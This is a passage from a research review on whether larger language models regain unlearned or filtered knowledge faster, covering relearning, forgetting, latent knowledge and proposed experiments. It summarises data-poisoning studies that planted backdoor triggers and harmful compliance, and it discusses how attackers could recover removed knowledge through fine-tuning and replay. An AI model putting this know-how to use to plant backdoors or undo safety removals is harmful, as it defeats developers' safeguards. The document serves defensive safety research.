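The dispute over units would largely end if researchers published each model's parameter count, pretraining tokens, recovery tokens on the removed subject and total recovery tokens. Readers could then convert between the units, as in the first table with Glarou and Jaggi's figures, and estimate the exponent a. If researchers also published the whole curve of score against tokens, instead of only the point where it crosses a target, readers could apply a fixed target and a same-size baseline to the same attack.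 The deficit before the attack should be reported separately because it can move in the opposite direction from the number of tokens needed for recovery.

Varying the length of pretraining at a fixed model size would show how much of a trend in the share comes only from its denominator, but almost all the filtering studies change both together because compute-optimal training requires it.

Smaller fine-tuning steps would also help. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered in about three steps, too few to tell whether the drop of a quarter with model size is real. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, using a quarter of the text per step changed the number of tokens needed for recovery. Recoveries that finished within ten steps took 0.42 to 0.94 times as many tokens, while those that took 25 steps or more needed 1.1 to 1.65 times as many. If medical fine-tuning behaves similarly, smaller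 steps would lower the measured number of tokens needed to undo filtering and slightly raise the number needed to undo DETER in the two largest models, so the current figures may understate DETER's lead at those sizes.

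## Whether larger models learn new facts from fewer examples

Fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge, but it can also teach that knowledge afresh, so some of what an attacker gains may be ordinary learning. In chess, even an arbitrary replacement rule became quicker to learn as Marosi and Antal's models improved. If larger models learn any new fact from fewer examples, they will also regain removed facts from fewer examples, however thorough the removal was. So it helps to know how many times models of different sizes must train on an unfamiliar fact before they can produce it.

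### Storing a new sentence

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The models trained on 600 sentences from 2022 blog posts, recent enough that none had trained on them before. After one, two or three passes over the sentences, each model had to complete every sentence from its first half.

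After one pass, no model came close to perfect recall. The best models, typically the larger ones, did very well after two passes and most of the others after three, so larger models typically needed about one fewer pass. With strings of random words, every model was still near chance after two passes, and only the best did well after three. Orhan searched over learning rates and batch sizes for each experiment, using about 20,000 runs, so badly chosen settings probably don't explain why the smaller models lagged.

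An easier test showed almost no difference between sizes. Orhan compared the loss on a trained sentence with the loss on a copy that had one word replaced by a synonym. After a single pass, nearly all the models had a lower loss on the trained version in the great majority of cases. Even a small model evidently retains something from one exposure, and extra size mainly helps it turn what it retained into a full answer.

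The amount of pretraining made little difference in Orhan's experiment. Orhan trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 143 million tokens, 0.04% as many as the released model of the same design. The two recalled new sentences about equally well, and the briefly trained one was slightly better with some of the random material. Marosi and Antal, however, found that general progress made a withheld skill much easier to regain. Memorising a sentence probably draws less on related knowledge than learning a chess rule does.

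Size makes even less difference in newer models. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database, such as which drug targets which protein. Before fine-tuning, six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered 3.8% to 6.0% of the questions correctly, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

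In one experiment, each model was trained only on the few facts behind a single question, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, until it could recall them all. When all the weights were updated, this took 2.1 passes for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 with 3 billion. For Llama 3.2, it took 2.6 passes with 1 billion parameters and 2.4 with 3 billion. Training a small LoRA adapter instead took about 10 or 11 passes at every size, four or five times as many. Doubling or tripling the model's size changed the number of passes by at most a fifth, in no consistent direction.

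Dai and colleagues also taught all six models 1,000 facts at once, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. After 50 passes, every model had stored at least 97% of the facts, so this result can't show which learned fastest.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) covers a wider range of sizes. It describes a search system in which a language model learns to answer a query with a web address. After two exposures to each pair of query and address, a model with 14 billion parameters ranked the right address first for 64.3% of the pairs it had trained on. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did slightly better, ranking the right address first for 67.4% after 16 exposures, and used about a quarter of the compute.

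Extra exposures need not be new text, which matters when recovery is measured in tokens. An attacker with few documents can train on them again, so a small model's need for more repetition only requires more compute. Recovery counts from a single pass through PubMed, like those of Glarou and Jaggi, don't account for this reuse.

### Rare facts in pretraining

Size makes a clearer difference in pretraining, where a model learns each fact alongside everything else in the corpus. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained models of four architectures, each at two sizes, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They estimated how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that mentioned both of its parts, such as a country and its capital. To test a model, they turned each possible answer into a statement and counted the one the model gave the highest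 probability as its answer.

They modelled the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where x is the number of mentions and α is fitted separately for each model. A higher α means that the model learns more from each mention. Setting the probability to one half gives the number of mentions at which a model is as likely to be right as wrong, which is the last column of the table.

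| Architecture | Parameters | Accuracy, fewer than 1,024 mentions | Accuracy, 1,024 or more | Mentions for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 26.2% | 83.4% | 840 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% | 320 |
| Llama | 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% | 240 |
| Llama | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% | 110 |
| xLSTM | 247 million | 26.4% | 79.4% | 710 |
| xLSTM | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% | 280 |
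| Mamba-2 | 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% | 660 |
| Mamba-2 | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% | 210 |

The larger model did better on the rarer facts in all four pairs, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On the frequent facts, it did better in two pairs and worse in two. Christoph and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly on rare facts. In percentage points, however, the scores were further apart on frequent facts, though the differences didn't consistently depend on model size.

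The last column suggests that less than doubling a model's size more than halves the number of mentions it needs. However, the fitted curve is so flat that a small error in α changes this estimate a lot. The counts are also rough, because a sentence can mention a country and a city without saying that one is the capital of the other. The Llama model with 208 million parameters needed fewer mentions than the GPT-2 model with 355 million, so architecture can matter more than size over this range. Christoph and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues above 1 billion parameters.

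In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using invented tasks instead of facts. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add two tokens in modular arithmetic. The researchers mixed examples into ordinary pretraining text at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at the lower rates. They also did well on held-out examples, so they had learned the rules and not just the examples.

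The explanation that Huang and colleagues propose is competition for space. In a simplified model with room for N features, training keeps the N most useful ones, where

usefulness of a feature = frequency of its task × how much of the task it explains

A rare task ranks low, so a model represents it only when N is large enough. A small model also forgets what it gained from one rare example before the next arrives, because updates from common text undo it.

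Fine-tuning on the removed subject alone takes away most of this competition, since the subject makes up all the training text. The advantage of larger models on rare material may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they relearn under attack. This advantage matters more when filters are imperfect, because the documents a filter misses are the kind of rare material that larger models learn better. Any such effect was too weak, however, to reverse the trend in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. Competition would return if an attacker mixed the removed subject with other text to protect the model's general ability.

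### What the poisoning experiments add

Studies of how models learn behaviours, mostly work on data poisoning, have covered larger models and more sizes than studies of how they learn facts. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful, for five passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The harmful examples taught a model to comply with dangerous requests, to speak badly of a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

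Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests and political bias, but not for insecure code. For dangerous requests, each unit increase in the logarithm of model size added 0.063 to a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suspect that this may be because the family's training used distillation, or because its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

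An earlier study found a similar pattern with less evidence. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 planted examples to make models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters for ten passes over the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled negative texts more than twice as often as the smallest one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected when Wan and colleagues planted examples to make models produce useless output on any task.

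The results for pretraining are different. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

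This result corresponds to a = 0, where a is the exponent that relates recovery tokens to model size, because the number of tokens was the same at every size. Larger models might still learn faster from each sample if the extra ordinary text they train on dilutes the samples enough to cancel the advantage. To check for dilution, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about as well, which suggests there was little dilution for faster learning to offset. The simpler reading is that size made no difference to learning speed for this behaviour.

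They also found that a model needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of separate training steps on the new material, almost regardless of how much of it each step contains. If that also holds for relearning, using a lot of material in each step could make token counts look similar for models of every size.

A constant number of samples for learning one behaviour doesn't imply a constant number for learning a whole subject. All 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents were examples of the same rule, whereas medical papers contain thousands of separate facts, and a model needs to see each one separately. The comparison is closer for a subject's vocabulary and format, because every paper on the subject uses much the same ones. That may be why Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed nearly the same number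 of tokens at every size.

Bowen and colleagues also raise the possibility that larger models' safety training is easier to undo, rather than that larger models learn faster. A model that complies with dangerous requests after fine-tuning already had the ability to do so and had only learned to refuse. It resembles an unlearned model whose knowledge is still in the weights, but not a perfectly filtered model, which has no hidden knowledge to recover. Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether the trend with size is weaker for harmless behaviours, since faster learning would apply equally to harmful and harmless ones.

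### Using a fact in a new question

A model can complete a sentence it has trained on without being able to use the fact in any other way. Dai and colleagues tested whether models could use the facts by asking chained questions. For example, the fine-tuning data might state that a certain protein is present in embryos and that a certain drug targets that protein, and the question would be which drug targets proteins present in embryos. The table shows the results for the 1,000 biomedical facts after 50 passes.

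| Model | Parameters | Recall of single facts | Chained questions | Chained questions after moving activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

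Larger models answered more chained questions correctly on this dataset, but every model got less than a fifth of them right. On the academic facts, scores were between 4.6% and 8.2%, and they didn't rise with size in the Llama models.

For the last column, Dai and colleagues copied the activations for a question's starting item, such as a protein or drug, from one layer of the model to another and let the model continue. This added no information, yet the model then correctly answered many questions it had failed, so the facts were in the model but not in the layers that combine facts. The column is an upper bound because it counts a question as correct if copying between any pair of layers produced the answer.

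Size helped much more when Dai and colleagues asked the Qwen models to reason through the two parts of each question before answering. The scores rose to 13.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 28.8% at 3 billion and 39.0% at 7 billion, and the gap between the smallest and largest model grew from under 5 percentage points to almost 26. A test that requires an immediate answer may therefore miss most of a larger model's advantage in using a relearned fact, and an attacker can let the model reason. But the same prompt made all three models much worse on questions that asked what two entries had in common.

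Repeated exposure is a good substitute for size when a model only has to store information, but not when it has to use that information in a new way. In *Octen-WebGR*, the 0.6-billion-parameter model found the right address for 17.9% of unseen queries after two exposures to each training pair. After 16 exposures, this fell to 14.5%, barely above the 13.7% the model scored before training on those pairs, although it recalled the training pairs much better. With two exposures, performance on unseen queries rose with size, reaching 22.1% at 14 billion parameters.

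Varied training text helps more than repetition, though a model may need a lot of it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B on documents presenting 40 false statements as true. The model's belief rate, which measures how far it accepted the statements, was 0.08 with one document per statement, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. By comparison, most of Orhan's models could recite a sentence after three passes. The false statements may have been harder to teach because they conflicted with what the model had already learned. The experiment covered only one model size.

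*New News* (2025) taught invented news to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training on paraphrases did little to help the model answer questions that depended on the news, but training on the news's implications, or on questions and answers the model had written itself, helped considerably. An attacker who wants usable knowledge would therefore do better to train on questions with answers than on more versions of the same text.

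### Separating new learning from a leftover trace

When a larger model recovers removed facts from fewer examples, it may be learning faster, or it may have kept more of the original knowledge. Checking beforehand that the model fails questions on the facts doesn't show which. Dai and colleagues used such a check to confirm that their facts were new, but a well-unlearned model would also fail those questions, even with most of the knowledge still in its weights.

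A test that separates the two needs a comparison set of facts that no model has trained on, and it needs to be run at each size:

1. Take several sizes from one model family, remove the same facts from each, and train a matching never-trained model of each size on text without those facts.
2. Make a comparison set by shuffling the answers among the removed facts, so that both sets have the same wording and the same possible answers.
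3. Fine-tune one copy of each model on the true facts and another on the shuffled ones, choosing the best learning rate for each size.
4. Test after one, two, four and eight exposures, before every model reaches the ceiling, with both direct questions and new ones that require the fact.
5. Leave some of the removed facts out of the fine-tuning data and test those as well.

For each model, the saving on true facts is

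saving = exposures needed for the shuffled facts ÷ exposures needed for the true facts

Faster learning in general lowers both numbers and leaves the saving unchanged, while a trace lowers only the second. The never-trained models are necessary because true facts can be easier to learn even without a trace, as Marosi and Antal found with capitals. Shuffled answers may also clash with whatever an unlearned model still retains, which would slow its learning and make the trace look larger. Testing entirely invented facts would show how much of the saving comes from this clash.

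Suppose that a never-trained model has a saving (the exposures needed to learn shuffled facts divided by those needed for true ones) of 2 at both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. If the unlearned 1-billion-parameter model needs 12 exposures for the shuffled facts and 3 for the true ones, its saving is 4. If the unlearned 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 and 2, its saving is also 4, and it recovers faster only because it learns faster. If it instead needs 8 and 1, its saving is 8, and it has kept more of what the developer tried to remove. Facts left out of the fine-tuning data give an independent check, as in Deeb and Roger's test on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the comparison across sizes has yet to be made for factual knowledge.

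## Whether larger models forget less and keep knowledge that tests miss

A trace of a removed fact can speed up relearning only if it survives the removal. Unlearning works by further training, and further training on almost anything damages some of what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If larger models forget less during further training, they may also keep more of the knowledge a developer tries to remove, even when the developer's test doesn't detect it.

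### Forgetting as models grow

Most research on pretrained models suggests that larger ones forget less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found this in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that representations overlap less in larger models, so changing one disturbs the others less. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021), larger models also forgot less when they trained on 5 or 15 varied tasks in a row. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that larger language models also forget less of the text they memorise during training.

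In contrast, Yun Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* that forgetting became more severe as models grew from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The choice of measure could explain part of the conflict. In an invented example, fine-tuning on something else lowers a small model's score on a four-choice exam from 35% to 30%, and a large model's from 65% to 52%. The large model has lost more points (13 against 5) and a larger share of its starting score (20% against 14%). But guessing alone would score about 25%, so the small model has lost half of the knowledge that the exam could detect, and the large one only about a third.

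The result also depends on how long the developer pretrained each model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of forgetting to a lack of spare capacity. A nearly full model has to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. The paper cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Compute-optimal training leaves much of that capacity free, but developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter so that they perform well and stay cheap to run.

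Marek and colleagues pretrained models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss on Spanish. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more English. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same loss on English, the larger ones forgot less. Penalising changes in the models' English predictions reduced forgetting, but under a strong penalty the small or heavily trained models never reached the Spanish target. Larger models also forgot less when pretrained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematics.

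This comparison doesn't isolate size. A larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, so the larger models had also trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Under compute-optimal training, models of every size get the same number of tokens per parameter, so spare capacity gives no clear reason for larger models to forget less. Spare capacity also doesn't explain why forgetting would worsen with size in a model family that shares one pretraining corpus, since the larger models in such a family have more of it.

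Training settings may matter as much as size. Marek and colleagues found less forgetting after pretraining with a high learning rate and after fine-tuning with a low one. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar benefit from an optimiser that steers pretraining towards weights that can shift a little without raising the loss. The benefit did not shrink as models grew, and pretraining loss was no better than with a standard optimiser. Two models of equal size and loss can therefore forget at different rates, which complicates comparisons between generations.

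Replay, which mixes text from the original training distribution into fine-tuning, reduced forgetting far more than extra model size did. Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model itself works about as well as the real data. An attacker could presumably use replay to relearn a removed subject without ruining the model's other abilities.

### Why old knowledge might survive in a larger model

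Huang and colleagues, who found that only larger models learn rare tasks, derive a reason why ordinary training overwrites less in them. In their simplified model, the update that common tasks push onto the weights has a limited size:

update from common tasks ≤ 2 × √(λ × δ)

Here δ is the part of the common tasks that the model can't yet explain, and λ depends only on the data. A larger model explains more of the common tasks, so δ is smaller. If δ falls to a quarter of its value, the limit halves.

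The argument applies when a developer tries to remove a subject by continuing to train the model on other text. It applies much less to gradient ascent, which directly targets the unwanted knowledge.

Early training can also affect a model in ways that tests of the early material miss. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then mostly on the correct ones. Afterward, networks of every size did poorly on the original random labels, but the smallest were worse at the real task than networks trained on it from the start. This harm almost vanished in large enough networks, where the units most active on the random labels overlapped less with those most active on the real task.

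Such separation might let old knowledge remain intact in a large network. Harwani and Zheng measured how early training affected later learning, but not whether the random labels were quick to relearn, so they did not test this. The benefit of size was also missing in their language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, the larger of which trained on more text. At all three sizes, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher loss on English than models that began with English.

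### Unlearned questions and surviving biographies

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, compared model sizes after deliberate unlearning. They invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. They also wrote 60,000 questions with answers, such as which company a person worked for. The experiment had four steps:

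1. Train GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch for 100 passes. The training data contains every biography but the questions for only half of the people.
2. Check that the models can use what they learned. They completed biographies almost perfectly and scored about 80% on questions about the people whose questions they had not trained on.
3. Choose a sixth of the people and unlearn the questions about them for 20 passes, one attribute at a time. The questions the models trained on serve as the retain set, and no biography takes part.
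4. Test the models on the unlearned questions and on the matching biographies, by giving them the text up to the attribute and letting them continue. The score measures how far the wording overlaps with the correct answer.

Krishnan and colleagues tried gradient ascent, SimNPO and training the model to reply "I don't know". In the 20-million-parameter model, using gradient ascent to remove facts about employers lowered the score on the targeted questions below 20%. For people whom the unlearning did not target, the question score fell by 25%, while biography completion fell by only 10%. The method had therefore damaged the model's ability to answer questions more than its knowledge of the facts.

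The gap between formats widened with model size. After gradient ascent or SimNPO, larger models had lost more of their ability to answer the targeted questions than smaller ones had, yet they could complete more of the matching biographies. This was true both for people who appeared often in training and for people who appeared rarely, although frequent biographies were harder to remove at every size. Training models to say "I don't know" barely affected the biographies.

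A developer who tested the models only with questions would therefore judge the removal most successful in the largest model, even though it retained more of the information than the smaller ones. Anyone could recover the rest of a biography by typing its opening.

Spare capacity probably doesn't cause this trend. The facts about one person take up roughly 100 bits, so the facts about all 10,000 people take up about 1 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model could store 40 million bits.

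The unlearning settings are a more serious problem. Krishnan and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the two smaller models and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the two larger ones, and they also raised the weight on the retain loss from 20 to 25. Both changes make unlearning gentler, so the larger models might have kept more of their biographies for that reason alone. The largest model also had only 210 million parameters, and Krishnan and colleagues did not test how quickly the lost answers came back.

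### Fast suppression and slow loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from Yun Luo's, studied how a model can stop showing knowledge long before it loses it. Their main model was a transformer with 12.6 million parameters, which they trained on an artificial grammar instead of real language.

Each sequence in this grammar has 16 symbols, generated from a single starting symbol in four levels. At each level, each symbol becomes a pair of symbols, and in the main experiment it could do so by any of six interchangeable rules. After pretraining, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of these rules. They did not penalize the three deleted rules or give the model anything new to learn.

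The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules almost entirely. But it could still interpret them when they appeared in its input, and its internal representation of a deleted rule stayed nearly identical to that of the equivalent kept rule. This understanding broke down only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to two kinds of movement in the weights. Suppression comes from updates that consistently point the same way, so the weights move a distance proportional to η × t, where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. The slow loss comes from random differences between batches. These partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is then

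steps to suppress ∝ 1/η and steps to lose the representation ∝ 1/η²

Their runs at three learning rates fitted both rules. With a learning rate 10 times lower, suppression would take 10 times as long and losing the representation would take 100 times as long. A developer who cautiously uses a low learning rate and stops as soon as the model passes the test therefore leaves more of the representation intact.

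If the same rules held in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate alone could have produced much of the size trend. Their larger models used a rate 2.5 times lower for the same number of passes. At that rate, suppressing the knowledge would have taken 2.5 times as many steps, and losing the representation about 6 times as many. This estimate is rough, because gradient ascent targets the knowledge directly, unlike Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning.

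Strong enough weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, also made the deleted rules disappear from the representation sooner. A strong pull towards the original weights preserved the rules in the representation throughout the run. Neither changed how fast the model stopped producing the rules, so the runs would have looked the same on a behavioural test.

### How relearning time changes with the stage of forgetting

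Luo and colleagues then retrained the model on the full grammar from different points in fine-tuning and counted the steps until it produced the deleted rules at close to their original rate. When retraining began after suppression but before the representation was gone, the model relearned the upper three levels of rules much faster than a new model learned them from random weights. When it began at the latest point, only the top level was still quicker to relearn, and the lower three took longer than learning from scratch. These times come from one random seed.

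Relearning took longer the more fine-tuning had come before, even while the representation was still intact, and it did not suddenly slow down when the representation disappeared. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and relearning had to reverse that.

They repeated the work in natural language with a model of about 34 million parameters, pretrained on 3.28 billion tokens of mixed English and French. Fine-tuning it on English alone stopped it from writing French within 100 steps, or about 3.3 million tokens. Retraining on both languages from that point restored its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps of English-only training, recovery took almost as long as in a model that had only ever trained on English. This model therefore lost most of its head start in relearning French soon after it stopped writing French, with about 1% as many tokens as pretraining.

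That loss is much more complete than the one Deeb and Roger found for pretrained facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. Model size might explain the difference, but so might the kind of knowledge, the method or the amount of training. Luo and colleagues did not compare sizes systematically, but they fine-tuned two existing coding models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single style of indentation or text formatting. They found a similar delay in only some cases.

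### What counts as evidence of latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that remains in a model's weights even though the model fails a test of it. The clearest evidence of it comes from testing the model in another format. Krishnan and colleagues' models, for example, completed biographies after failing questions about the same information. A model that correctly gives an arbitrary birthday in any format must have stored it. Failure is little proof that the knowledge is gone, because nobody can try every format. When Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it almost always finished the sequence with kept rules, although it had understood the first half.

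Some test formats are also too easy. In a separate experiment, Krishnan and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether stated answers were true or false. For some facts, its score hardly changed after it had stopped giving the answer itself. The stated answers all appear to have been correct, so a model that tended to say "true" would also have scored well.

Probing instead involves training a small classifier to read a piece of information from the model's activations, without changing the model. The results can mislead if the classifier learns the answer from its own training examples. Luo and colleagues avoided this by training their classifier only on sequences with kept rules and testing it on sequences with deleted ones. But a probe may also find information that the model no longer uses when it writes. In their experiment, the input contained the information, and the probe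 showed that the model could still interpret it. This does not show whether a model remembers a fact, such as a date, that the prompt does not contain.

Quick relearning matters most to an attacker because it measures the return of the ability itself, but it alone doesn't prove that any of the knowledge was left. Luo and colleagues' English-only model learned French faster than a model with random weights. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. The lowest level of grammar rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even when the probe could still read them perfectly, because the model first had to undo the suppression.

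A fourth kind of evidence, repairing a model from a copy of its earlier weights, is weaker than it seems. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on seven tasks each. Of the 14 resulting models, 13 did drastically worse on at least one unrelated benchmark. Their repair compares each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, keeps the strongest directions of change and discards the many weak ones, which resemble random noise. On average, it recovered 81% of the lost scores and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task, with no further training.

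This fits the idea that random drift causes part of forgetting. However, discarding a change restores the original weights in that direction, and the original weights had the ability. The repair therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still had the ability, and an attacker with only an unlearned model could not use this repair.

### Testing whether size preserves the trace

The shuffled-answer test described earlier can separate a leftover trace from faster learning. It can't show whether size preserved the trace or whether something that changes along with size did. Spare capacity and the learning rate are the main suspects, so an experiment has to vary them separately:

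1. Pretrain models of at least four sizes, from about 100 million to 10 billion parameters, with several random seeds. Train one set on a fixed number of tokens per parameter and another on the same corpus at every size.
2. Mix the same invented biographies into every corpus, with the same number of mentions per person. Train a matching model of each size on biographies of other people, so that it never learns these ones.
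3. Unlearn the questions about these people with one method, at several learning rates for each size. Stop each run when its score on the questions reaches the same low level, not after a fixed number of passes, and record how far the weights have moved relative to their original size.
4. Continue some runs for 10 and 100 times as many steps, to see when suppression turns into loss.
5. At every stopping point, test biography completion. Then run Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning a copy on half of the people and testing it on the other half, and subtract the never-trained model's score after the same fine-tuning.

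If the difference grows with size in both sets of models when learning rates are the same, size itself preserves the trace. If it grows only among models trained on the same corpus, spare capacity is the more likely cause. If it stops growing with size once every model uses the same learning rates, the larger models kept more because developers had used gentler unlearning on them.

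## How often a fact appeared in pretraining and how hard it is to remove

Larger models are usually trained on more text, so they have usually been trained on the removed facts more often than smaller models. Under compute-optimal training, a fact that appears once in every 100 million tokens comes up 200 times for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2,000 times for one with 10 billion. If frequent facts are harder to remove, removal will seem harder in the larger model even if size itself makes no difference.

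A simple formula separates the two influences. Suppose that the fine-tuning tokens needed to recover a removed fact follow

recovery tokens ∝ N^s × E^e

where N is the number of parameters, E is the exposure, meaning the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining, and s and e are exponents. When exposure grows in proportion to size, the right-hand side becomes N^(s + e), so an experiment that scales both together can only measure the sum. In an invented example with s = 0.3 and e = −0.4, the sum is −0.1. Larger models would then recover the fact with slightly fewer tokens, although size alone made recovery harder.

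Exposure to a fact doesn't always grow with model size. A phone number that appears on one web page is more likely to be in a larger corpus, but it won't appear there ten times. Some developers train models of several sizes on the same corpus, which keeps exposure constant.

### Common and rare facts in the same model

Krishnan and colleagues pretrained models on invented biographies of 10,000 people. One sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies as the others. Each extra biography used newly drawn sentence templates, so the wording varied while the facts stayed the same. By the end of pretraining, the models answered unseen questions about both groups almost equally well.

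After gradient ascent on the questions about employers, the model with 20 million parameters did about equally badly on those questions for people who had appeared often in pretraining and people who had appeared rarely. But it still scored about 20 points higher at completing the biographies of people who had appeared often. Facts about them also survived better at all three larger model sizes, and with SimNPO as well as gradient ascent.

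Within each size, unlearning used the same settings for common and rare people. Comparing these groups is therefore cleaner than comparing sizes, where the learning rate also changed. All four sizes trained on the same corpus, so exposure can't explain why the larger models kept more of the biographies. If the corpus had grown with the models, greater exposure would presumably have made the trend steeper.

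The exception was training the models to reply "I don't know", where frequency made no difference because biography completion never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the models simply memorised the reply, which had never appeared in their pretraining data.

To test real facts, they used OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. They counted how often the two parts of each fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. They sorted the facts by this count into three equal groups, and unlearned 100 facts from either the rare or the common group while using the middle group as the retain set. The table gives the median count in each group.

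| Facts | Rare | Middle | Common | Common ÷ rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts (ZSRE) | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |

For the same damage to the model's other abilities, common facts were harder to unlearn than rare ones in all three datasets. In some runs, the model kept answering reworded questions about the common facts. In others, it stopped answering but still labeled the correct answers true at least 99% of the time. The true-or-false format is lenient, but equally so for rare facts, whose scores fell further. Refusal training also removed rare facts more easily in OLMo. This fits the explanation for the exception in the small models, because a corpus as large as Dolma must contain "I don't know" many times.

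The counts are rough. The rare group of books includes *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, with 128 mentions alongside William Shakespeare, because the count covers only the full title. Such errors put some well-known facts in the rare group, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Common facts may also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, Dolma probably contains more text about China than about Aruba, and that text could help the model retain its knowledge of China's capital. The biographies don't have this problem, since Krishnan and colleagues chose at random which people would be common.

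These experiments show that frequent facts are harder to suppress, but none of them tested relearning, so they do not show that frequent facts return with less data. The closest evidence on relearning is a small experiment by Hu and colleagues with lists of first names, in which unlearned pairs that had occurred more often returned more reliably.

### Recall as a joint function of size and frequency

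Before unlearning, a model's size and how often a subject appeared in its training data both affect how well the model knows that subject. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked each reference against databases of publications, and another model judged whether it was relevant. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers used the number of papers about a topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research, as a stand-in for how often the topic appeared in training. The count ranged from 32 papers on preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million on climate change.

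For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

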